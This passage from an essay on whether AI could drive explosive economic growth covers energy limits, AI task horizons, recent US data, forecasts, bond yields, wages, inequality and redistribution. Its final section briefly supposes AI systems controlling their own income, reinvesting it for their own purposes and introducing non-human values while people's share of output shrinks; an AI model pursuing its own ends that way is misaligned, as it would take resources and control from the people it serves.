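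Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people are far from that point. Giving everyone in a country the living standard of its richest residents would raise output at least ten- or a hundredfold. At 30% a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 18 years, so limits on demand might end explosive growth without preventing it from starting. They add that machines could own property and buy things, and that energy use or military strength could grow explosively even if the market value of consumer goods did not.

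The essay's third criticism is that today's property rights and laws probably could not survive much faster growth in rich countries. China grew quickly, but it started from a low base and copied technology that other countries already had. According to the essay, Erdil and Besiroglu are implicitly forecasting a change of regime. They do not answer this point directly, and it is harder to quantify than the other criticisms.

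The essay concludes that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, until the economy settles at an "absurdly high" standard of living. It does not expect growth ever to reach 30% "on a sustained basis". This conflicts with Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict less than it seems to, because a short boom could fit both. Their definition of explosive growth requires only one year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%.

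### How long could fast growth last?

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 6,000 times the 20 terawatts of energy that people use. If each unit of output always needed the same amount of energy, an economy growing 30% a year would need all of that sunlight in about 33 years, and one growing 3% a year would need it in about 290. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the ratio of sunlight to energy use range from about 1,000 to 10,000, which changes these times only slightly.

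| Energy available, as a multiple of present use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | 72 | 26 |
| 6,000 | 290 | 91 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 310 | 97 | 35 |
| 19 trillion (everything the Sun gives off) | 1,030 | 320 | 117 |

People could not capture all the sunlight the Earth absorbs without destroying farms and forests. If they could use only 1% of it, an economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in 16 years. Using energy more efficiently would prolong slow growth much more than fast growth. If the energy needed for each unit of output fell by 2% a year, an economy growing by 3% a year could keep growing for about 930 years instead of 290 before it needed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, but one growing by 30% would gain less than three years.

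Erdil and Besiroglu consider physical limits a weak objection because the limits are so far away. They estimate that physics would allow enough computing on Earth to run about 10¹⁷ simulated workers, more than ten million for every person alive. This is a good answer to the claim that physics would prevent explosive growth from starting, but physical limits could still end it, since a workforce that grew by 30% a year would pass that number within about 60 years.

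Even today's growth rate cannot last for many thousands of years. Karnofsky calculates that growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would multiply world output by about 3 × 10⁷⁰. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy larger than the whole world's today. At 30% a year, output would multiply by 10⁷⁰ in little more than 600 years.

One reply is that economic value need not rise and fall with the use of energy or matter. A new song uses no more electricity than an old one, and a better medicine may need fewer atoms than the one it replaces. The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that value exists only because people want things. On this view, a distant planet made of diamond would be worth nothing. The essay also gives the example of people who live in virtual worlds and own a thousand cars for the price of the electricity.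 But if pleasures became almost free, measured output might fall while people's lives improved.

How far value can grow without more energy depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy, so the bottleneck argument applies here too. Suppose energy accounts for 5% of national income and its supply stops growing while all other inputs become unlimited. Output could rise at most 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is 0.5, and 160,000-fold if it is 0.8. Value could therefore keep growing long after energy use stopped growing, but even the larger increase would allow only about 400 more years of growth at 3% a year, a tiny period on Karnofsky's timescale.

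### What "permanent" can mean

Faster growth can be "permanent" only until physical limits or some other bottleneck stops it. But if output rises quickly for a while, its level can stay far above its old path even after growth slows again.

The table shows world output on four possible paths, as a multiple of today's output. It assumes that output cannot rise more than 6,000-fold, the limit that energy would set at today's efficiency.

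| Path | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year throughout | 1.3 | 4.4 | 19 | 6,000 |
| 30% for ten years, then 3% | 14 | 45 | 197 | 6,000 |
| 30% for ten years, then 0.5% | 14 | 17 | 22 | 59 |
| 30% until the limit | 14 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The three fast paths differ only after the first ten years. On the second path, output stays about ten times higher than it would have been without the boom, until the energy limit removes the difference. On the fourth, the new growth rate lasts only 33 years, and the result is again a higher level of output. An economy that grew by 3% throughout would reach the same level about 260 years later.

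On the third path, growth speeds up and then falls below today's rate for good. An economy that had kept growing by 3% would overtake this one after about 105 years. Jones and Tonetti describe a similar future, with a much slower boom, if a few essential tasks always need people. Output might not level off at a limit, and in Roodman's resource simulation it collapsed after the boom.

Bottlenecks and physical limits are easier to reconcile with a boom followed by a plateau than with centuries of rapid growth. The difference might matter little to people alive at the time, because 33 years of 30% annual growth would fill most of a working life and leave the world economy thousands of times larger.

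## Is there any sign of a break so far, and what is expected?

The world economy has not sped up so far. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.4% in 2027, slightly below the 2025 rate, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). AI has improved much faster than the economy has grown. Either AI's effect on growth is delayed, or AI does less for growth than its abilities suggest.

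### How long a task can AI plan and finish?

The usual yardstick for long tasks is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent has a given chance of success. METR times people on software tasks and runs each AI model about eight times on each one, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It then fits a curve, which we can write as:

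chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, its horizon was at least 16 hours, or two working days. That is about eight doublings in three years. Companies have released stronger models since, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it said its June figures were not robust. The March figure is therefore the latest usable one, and it is a lower bound. If the horizon kept doubling every four to seven months, the range Tadepalli uses, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours between mid-2028 and spring 2030.

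A 50% chance of success is low for most real work. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to four hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of up to ten minutes. METR's tasks are also easier to judge than most jobs, because they have clear goals and a computer can usually check the result. Someone planning a factory has to negotiate with suppliers, revise the goal halfway through, and wait months to learn whether a decision was right. An AI system could reach a one-year horizon on METR's tasks and still be unable to do the planning Roodman describes.

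### What the national accounts show

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth a full year would bring at the same pace, so GDP rose by about 1.06% over the three months. Gross domestic income, which adds up what people and firms earn and should in principle match GDP, grew at an annual rate of 4.4%.

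One fast quarter is weak evidence of a change. Third-quarter growth was first estimated at 3.4%, then revised up by almost a percentage point to 4.3%. A chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth ranging from 0.1% to 4.3% since the start of 2025, and it had reached 4% in the second quarter of that year. In October the IMF forecast American growth of 2.3% for 2026 as a whole.

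Productivity is a better place to look, because machines that replaced workers would raise output per hour of human work. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Had it kept growing at the earlier pace, it would now be about 4.5% lower.

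AI can explain only part of this improvement, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT was released. The new pace is not unusual either, since productivity grew faster in the late 1990s and in the decades after the Second World War.

War in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, but the IMF credits investment in AI with offsetting much of the damage. A steady world growth rate therefore does not prove that AI has had no effect. The gains are narrow, though, with only 32 countries now accounting for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April.

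### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP through investment in it and through its use. A new data centre counts as investment even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. Using AI adds to output only when people or firms produce more with it, and a lasting change in the growth rate would need such gains.

So far, the AI construction boom is much easier to see than any break in growth. In the first estimate for the third quarter, US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and in software at 9.6%, while housing investment fell (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Furman (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP.

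Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Since mid-2024, spending on data centres has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 90% of the computers come from abroad, so he assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports and only the rest adds directly to American output. He estimates that the extra spending had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend.

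These are effects on the level of output, built up over about two years, so the boom has added roughly 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Capital Economics, a consultancy, gives a similar figure for AI investment alone in 2025, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). That is about twice Furman's estimate for the building itself, but both are small.

Investment raises the growth rate only while it rises faster than the rest of the economy. In Furman's simulation, if spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP above trend, GDP ends 2028 about 0.45% higher than without the boom. If the boom ends and the gains in share prices disappear, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a percentage point in the next. The boom has also displaced other projects by raising interest rates. Private investment in everything except computers, communications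 equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP since 2023–24.

Imports that are subtracted from American GDP still count toward gross world product, because they are another country's output. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). The effect on world output is therefore larger than the American figures suggest, but it still comes from building the hardware.

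Furman's simulation leaves out any gains from using AI. He believes these gains have begun to appear, but calls the signs debatable and not large. In the machine-labour model, growth speeds up because the machines' output pays for more machines, but CBS News reports that the profits AI companies hope for remain largely unrealised. Capital Economics thinks these companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify spending at the planned rate, and considers revenue that high very unlikely.

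### Why output can lag behind capability

Software developers took up AI early, so their work offers the best evidence on how far faster work leads to more output. A study of 802 developers (He et al., 2026) found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, so this figure measures activity, and a developer can double it by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

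Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A bottleneck could produce this gap. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, checking it and fixing it. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a team finishes 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, it would finish only about 56% more. Further progress in coding would then matter less than progress in the other stages.

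Software is also only about 2% of the American economy, so producing 30% more of it would give GDP a one-time increase of about 0.6%. National growth could change much more if the same tools worked across offices, hospitals and building sites, but Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, which gives a reason to doubt that this will happen soon. They also distinguish between whether a job can be automated and whether it actually is. A firm may keep people in a job that a machine could do equally well at the same cost, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly, as happened with electricity.

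A small but fast-growing activity can also have little effect on total growth for years, like the new sector in Hanson's model. Suppose fully automated production is worth 0.1% of the rest of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. Total growth is 3.1% at first, 3.7% after three years, 5.6% after five and about 19% after eight. National accounts would look the same at the start if the doubling were about to stop, so we cannot tell from today's figures which case we are in.

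### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on climate and growth, looked for earlier warning signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply. He tested whether information can replace other things easily enough to cause this, either in what people buy or in how firms produce.

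The demand-side test is whether Baumol's cost disease runs in reverse. If the elasticity of substitution between information products and everything else is above 1, people spend a larger share of their income on information products as these get cheaper, and the whole economy eventually grows as fast as the information sector. Nordhaus found that substitution was too weak for this. The developer study weakly suggests the same, since releases increased without a matching rise in downloads.

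On the production side, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 would have several visible effects. Capital's share of income would rise, and so would the amount of capital used per unit of output. Information equipment would come to dominate the capital stock. Productivity growth would speed up. Wages would also grow faster, even as their share of income fell, because each worker would have ever more capital to work with.

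The table sets Nordhaus's results beside recent American figures, which are rough counterparts to his measures.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Labour's share of business output is 53.0%, the lowest since 1947 |
| Capital rises relative to output | No | A small rise at most |
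| Information equipment and software make up more of the capital stock | Yes, slowly | Investment in information equipment is growing much faster than other investment |
| Wage growth speeds up | No | Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in a year |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends and concluded that a singularity was probably a century or more away. Both trends have since become stronger. But even if labour's share fell by half a percentage point every year, capital's share would take 66 years to reach 80%. Labour's share can also fall for reasons other than machines replacing people, such as higher profits for firms with little competition.

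The entry for capital relative to output assumes that capital is worth about three times annual output. Extra investment of 1.3% of GDP a year then adds less than half a percent to the capital stock each year, before subtracting depreciation and the fall in other investment. Wage growth is evidence against a singularity, because real pay grew only about half as fast as productivity over the past year.

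The result for productivity has changed from a clear "no" to uncertain. Nordhaus's best measure would be total factor productivity, whereas output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. The tests also have a deeper weakness, because they extrapolate from a period when machines could not do the human part of the work.

### What forecasters expect

Most growth forecasts for the next few years are close to past rates, even when the forecasters expect impressive AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 experts on AI industry and policy, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, and annual growth in American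 GDP of 2.5%.

Official and private forecasters typically expect annual growth of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. An extra half a percentage point a year would leave the economy about 13% larger after 25 years, which is a large gain in income but far short of a break in the growth rate. The experts surveyed expected substantial economic effects in a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks.

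The IMF is more cautious. It calls the world's medium-term prospects "lackluster" and says it "remains to be seen" whether demand for AI will lead to faster productivity growth, Business Standard reports.

Researchers who take explosive growth seriously usually estimate its probability by assuming that AI will have certain capabilities, so their forecasts apply only if that assumption holds.

| Source | Forecast | Assumption about AI |
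|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 | 3.4% for the world and 2.3% for the United States in 2027 | Investment stays strong |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2.5% a year for the United States (median) | Whatever each respondent expects |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | 2.5% in 2075 | Machines improve as fast as in private business so far |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | 9.6% in 2040 | Machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
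| Clancy | 10–20% chance of about 20% a year for a decade | AI can do most or all human tasks |
| Besiroglu | 65% chance of the same | AI can do most or all human tasks |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 33–66% chance of at least 30% in some year this century | AI can do most or all human work |

The first two rows and the last three conflict less than they appear to. Someone who sees a 10% chance of 30% growth and a 90% chance of 2.5% growth has a median forecast of 2.5% but a probability-weighted average of 5.25%. Median forecasts can therefore hide serious concern about an unlikely boom. The survey does show that most of these respondents think growth will probably stay in its usual range even with large advances in AI by 2030.

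Economists' long-run forecasts also have little record of predicting turning points, such as the mid-century rise in American productivity growth. This is a reason to keep the range of forecasts wide, but it doesn't support any particular higher growth forecast.

### What interest rates imply

Bond prices reflect another forecast, made by investors who lose money if they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in a 2023 essay, and later in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, that expectations of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation.

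People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. The same is true of people who expect a catastrophe to kill them before they can spend their savings. Borrowers must offer both groups higher interest to persuade them to lend, so the argument does not depend on whether fast growth or catastrophe is more likely.

The saving rule given earlier, rearranged and with the risk of catastrophe added, gives the size of the effect:

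r = p + η × g + m

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, and m is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. As before, p stands for impatience and η for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If p is 1% and η is 1, growth of 1.7% gives an interest rate of 2.7%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Growth of 1.7% with a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe gives 7.7%.

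Actual rates have been far below the last two figures. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2.5% in 2025. Yields have surged more recently, but the IMF links this to the need to cut budget deficits. Inflation of 3.8% is another possible cause, and Brown notes that strong growth could give the Federal Reserve more room to raise rates. Higher yields alone are therefore not a sign that investors expect explosive growth.

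Chow and colleagues concluded in 2023 that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. That is right if it means investors were not confident of it, but long-term rates are much weaker evidence about modest probabilities. If there is a chance q that explosive growth or a catastrophe makes a bond's repayment almost worthless to its owner before the bond matures, buyers would pay only about (1 − q) times the usual price. The yearly yield on a T-year bond would then rise by −ln(1 − q) / T.

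| Chance of either outcome before the bond matures | Rise in a ten-year yield | Rise in a thirty-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 33% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A one-in-three chance of transformative AI within ten years should have an obvious effect on interest rates. A 10% chance within thirty years would add less than half a percentage point, which nobody could reliably distinguish from the effects of deficits and inflation.

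There are several objections to the saving rule. It treats the economy as one person who shares in all the growth. If workers expect machines to take their jobs, they may save more while they still earn wages, which would lower interest rates. People may also save to own some of the machines. If AI brings new goods that money cannot buy today, such as much longer lives, an extra dollar in the future may be worth more than the rule assumes.

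Investors may not have considered transformative AI. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who expects interest rates to rise can profit by borrowing now at a low fixed rate or betting against long-term bonds. The profit would come as soon as other investors changed their minds, before any boom or catastrophe. But such a bet can lose money for years first, and few investors can wait that long.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched. Investors evidently expect large profits from AI, but a few firms could earn those without world growth changing. Very fast growth would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount future profits, so it might not raise share prices much.

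Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the bond market more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth or greater danger, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, that means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes were less likely. All of these releases came before AI agents could complete tasks lasting a full working day.

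## Who would gain from much faster growth?

Growth that lasts only a few decades could still make the average person extremely rich. The table starts from an income of $10,000 a year per person and assumes a stable population and no inflation.

| Growth rate | Income per person after 20 years | Years until income is 20 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $18,000 | 101 |
| 10% | $67,000 | 31 |
| 30% | $1.9 million | 11 |

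Living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, as Korinek notes in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. At 30% a year, the average person would gain that much in little more than a decade. But the figures in the last column are averages, and most people could gain much less.

### What growth would bring by itself

Growth would make ending extreme poverty much more affordable. Paying everyone in the world $3 a day would take 11% of world income if the average income were $10,000 a year. After 20 years of growth at 10%, it would take 1.6%, and after 20 years at 30%, less than 0.1%. Somebody would still have to decide to pay, because a rising average does not by itself raise the incomes of people who own nothing and cannot find work.

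Faster research could help cure diseases. As an example of AI already speeding up science, Trammell and Korinek cite the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Demis Hassabis shared for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. A richer world could also afford to test many more drugs at once. But companies tend to study the diseases of patients who can pay, so a disease that mainly affects poor people might stay neglected unless governments or charities funded the work. Prices and patents would also affect who received a new treatment.

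Energy involves a similar choice. Research might make solar power much cheaper or make nuclear fusion practical. But if each unit of output needed as much energy as it does now, 20 years of 30% growth would raise energy use 190-fold, to about 3% of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Whether this energy came from clean sources would depend partly on their price and partly on what governments taxed or banned.

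GWP leaves out much of what people value. It does not count free time, so it would stay the same if people produced the same goods in half the hours. It also counts a dollar equally whoever receives it. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as in the earlier saving rule when η is 1. Then raising a poor person's income from $1,000 to $2,000 does as much good as raising a rich person's from $1 million to $2 million, although the second adds a thousand times as much to output.

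Work also gives many people a sense of purpose, which higher incomes would not replace. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, whereas in an economy run by machines they "would not be missed". Governments could respond by paying people to work, but Korinek and Megan Juelfs conclude that this makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they choose for themselves, such as giving structure to the day, or if it benefits society more widely.

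### Machines first help workers, then compete with them

Hanson compares workers with horses, which were useful for pulling carriages until cars replaced them. In his model, each job becomes more valuable when the other jobs are done well. As long as machines are expensive, they do only a few jobs, and as they get cheaper, they raise the value of the work people still do. Wages therefore rise with output per person, perhaps for a long time.

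This changes once machines can fill the remaining jobs at a competitive price. A firm will not pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that does the same work, so wages follow that cost. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, and wages then fall almost as fast. Within ten years, a wage of $40,000 would drop to $1,250, while output would rise about ninetyfold.

How a person fares depends on what they own. If someone with that $40,000 wage also earned $1,000 a year from a fixed share of the economy's capital, the income from capital would grow to about $90,000, more than making up for the lost wages. Someone without capital would have only the $1,250.

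Hanson's conclusion that wages would fall depends on two assumptions. If computer prices stopped falling, wages would stop falling too. Wages could also keep rising if people always spent a constant share of their income on services that only humans can provide, such as table service from a real waiter.

### When wages rise and when they fall

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanlike robots with immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as the existing workers, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, both groups can gain by specialising, and the existing workers' total wages rise, although some workers lose. Similarly, machines that are close but imperfect substitutes for people could make wages rise quickly, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero.

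Better robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment that people use, because owners invest where they earn the most. If equipment has a weight of 0.3 in the human part of the economy and robots become 10% more productive each year, the technology that people work with must improve by at least about 4.3% a year to keep wages from falling. Its historical rate is 2%.

Scarce land makes the outlook for wages worse, because people and machines compete for it. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and only machines improve, wages fall. If machines are imperfect substitutes, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is low enough. When land earns 5% of income, wages would fall only if that elasticity were above 20, meaning that machines were almost interchangeable with people.

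Wages may not move steadily toward the level these conditions imply. Trammell and Korinek report simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise at first, then fall and stay low once machines can do everything. They caution that the final level depends on details of the model that economists cannot observe in today's data.

### Wages tied to computing power

In Restrepo's model, pay depends on how much computing power a machine would need to copy a person's work. Suppose that copying an accountant's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $50,000 of goods a year. Employing the accountant frees that computing power for other uses, so the accountant's work is worth $50,000 a year. Because computing power is scarce, pay does not fall to zero even though machines can do the job, but it does not grow with the economy either.

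Workers whose jobs machines never take over, perhaps in hospitality, do no better, because firms would start to automate their work if their wages rose above the cost of doing it by machine.

As computing power grows, labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. If all work is bottleneck work, that share is H / (Q + H), where Q is again the world's computing power and H is the amount needed to copy all human work. Workers receive 10% of income when Q is nine times H, and 1% when Q is 99 times H.

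Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages stay at least as high as they were before such machines existed. He argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they earned less than that in the rest of the economy, moving them would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses its workers efficiently.

This guarantee fails if land or energy is also scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete with the machines for it. That helps explain why Restrepo and Hanson disagree. Restrepo assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In Hanson's model, output less than doubles when every input doubles, as would happen if land were limited, and wages can fall below what a person needs to survive.

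The guarantee also covers workers as a group, not each individual. If computing power is the main limit on automation, Restrepo expects people to move gradually from one task to another. If progress instead depends on new algorithms, a breakthrough could suddenly automate a task. People who could do no other work would then lose the extra pay they earned for a scarce skill.

### A larger economy with lower wages

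Total wages are output multiplied by labour's share of it. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60. Output then rises tenfold to 1,000, but labour's share falls from 60% to 3%. Workers receive 30 units, half as much as before, while income from capital rises from 40 units to 970.

| Labour's share after output rises tenfold | Total wages | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|
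| 60% | 600 | 400 |
| 30% | 300 | 700 |
| 6% | 60 | 940 |
| 3% | 30 | 970 |

Total wages fall in this example only if labour's share drops below 6%. Pay can therefore rise while labour's share falls, and it often has. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also find that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. These estimates come from economies where production still needed human workers, so they are weak evidence about full automation.

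*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) likewise finds that automation always raises output per worker but raises wages only if AI complements labour. In its model, wages fall if machines are perfect substitutes for people.

Most workers could gain little from a boom even well before full automation. In the most extreme of three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, which is not a forecast, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030. American GDP is 32% larger than it would be without AI, and unemployment is nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Labour's share of income falls from 60% to about 45%, according to the website The State of AI. Total wages are almost the same as without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher.

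### Who would own the machines?

If wages become a small part of income, what people own will largely determine how rich they are. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

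Trammell and Patel expect the real outcome to be more unequal, because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and a cheap house isn't useful for building or running robots. Company shares are more likely to gain, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022, and the Gini coefficient for public share ownership is above 0.9. Ownership of private AI companies is even more concentrated.

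The gap could then keep widening. Today, when rich people accumulate more capital, each machine has fewer workers to use it, so the return on capital falls and wages rise. Machines that need no workers would remove this check on inequality. Suppose one family reinvests 90% of its income from capital and another reinvests 50%. If both start with the same wealth and earn 5% a year, the first is about 1.5 times as rich as the second after 20 years. If they earn 30% a year, the first is more than seven times as rich.

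This argument depends on full automation. Trammell and Patel accept that if people remain essential for some goods and services, demand for their work could rise so much that labour's share of income increases.

### Rich and poor countries

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had many workers with few machines, so importing equipment and better methods raised output quickly. If machines can run without workers, this advantage disappears. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes would then stay roughly proportional to their starting capital per person. A country that started with a tenth as much capital per person as another would keep earning about a tenth as much, even if both grew by 30% a year.

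Oil, minerals or land could still attract investment, as American data centres in the Gulf states show. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Foreigners also own many of the natural resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Poor countries might also benefit less from AI before full automation. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that they may have fewer jobs that AI could soon take over, but also less of the infrastructure needed to use it. If foreign companies owned the AI that a country used, much of the income from it would go abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that this could make the country both more equal and poorer, because the owners would not be among its citizens.

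### Proposals for sharing the gains

Many of the proposals either tax the income from machines or spread their ownership. *Redistributive Policies* reviews most of the proposals, and Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* examines how taxes would have to change as labour becomes less important.

| Proposal | How it would work | Chief objection |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | The government pays everyone a regular sum without conditions | It needs a very large source of revenue |
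| Tax on capital, including robots and computing hardware | Owners pay part of their returns or wealth to the government | Investors can move their money abroad, and lower investment slows growth |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone receives a share in companies, which they cannot sell | Present owners must give up part of their holdings, or the government must buy them |
| Public wealth fund | The government invests in AI companies and shares the returns | The public bears the losses if it picks badly |
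| Windfall clause | AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits | The promise is voluntary |
| Permits for robots and computing hardware | The government limits their number, auctions permits and pays out the revenue | The limit holds back growth and requires close monitoring |
| Consumption tax | Everyone pays tax on what they buy | It takes a larger share of poor people's incomes |
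| Tax on land and natural resources | Owners pay for resources they cannot move or produce | These resources earn less than 5% of income |
| Tax on the use of AI software | Users pay for each unit of AI output | Software may become so abundant that it earns little |

A basic income would also have to grow with the economy. A fixed payment worth 20% of average income today would be worth 0.1% of average income after 20 years of 30% annual growth. Trials have generally found that such payments improve people's well-being and do little to discourage work, but no country has introduced a permanent scheme.

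*Redistributive Policies* favours either basic capital or a basic income that is funded by taxing income from capital and rises with it. It argues that once AI can do all essential thinking, the scarce input will be the hardware it runs on, and most income will go to the owners of that hardware. Basic capital also changes who owns the hardware, so owners have less to gain from hiding income or lobbying against payments. But if people could sell their shares, ownership would soon become concentrated again.

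Korinek and Lockwood would begin with a consumption tax. A tax on wages raises little once wages are a small part of income, and a tax on the ordinary return to capital discourages investment. A constant consumption tax avoids this discouragement because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. If the government returns the money in equal payments to everyone, poor people can gain overall, even though the tax alone takes a larger share of their income. Trammell and Patel object that a flat consumption tax would still allow ownership of capital to become completely concentrated in the long run.

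Discouraging investment would do more economic harm than it does today. In the earlier example of a machine-labour economy that grew by 30% a year, a tax that lowered investment from 25% to 20% of output would cut growth to 20%.

Faster growth would also make it easier for investors to avoid taxes on capital. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax rate. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at 100%. They conclude that an effective tax on capital would require international agreement, which may be harder to reach because a country that stayed out could quickly outgrow the rest. Redistribution would be easier to justify, however, since governments would no longer need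 to let people keep high incomes to encourage them to work.

### If machines produce mainly for machines

Output can grow rapidly while people consume very little of it. Gross world product includes new robots, chips and power stations as well as food and medical care. Suppose the economy produces 100 units and people consume 75 of them. If output rises to 1,000 units but 95% goes into building and running machines, people consume 50 units, a third less than before.

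People who own the machines might accept consuming less for a while because they expect to consume more later. They would not have that reason if AI systems controlled their own income and reinvested it for their own purposes. Erdil and Besiroglu argued that limited human demand need not stop growth, because machines could own property and buy things. But in that case, growth might not benefit people. Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, expected that machines would push human wages very low and introduce non-human values that would help shape the future.

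*Redistributive Policies* describes a scenario in which AI systems respect human property and run their own economy, which grows much faster than the human one. People could live much as they do now while their share of the world economy shrank towards zero. Inequality among people might fall, so neither world growth nor the usual measures of inequality would show that they were missing out.

A consumption tax would raise little from an economy in which machines reinvest all their output, because the tax doesn't apply to reinvested output. Korinek and Lockwood therefore propose taxing AI capital directly at that stage. They compare setting the tax rate to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at around 4%.

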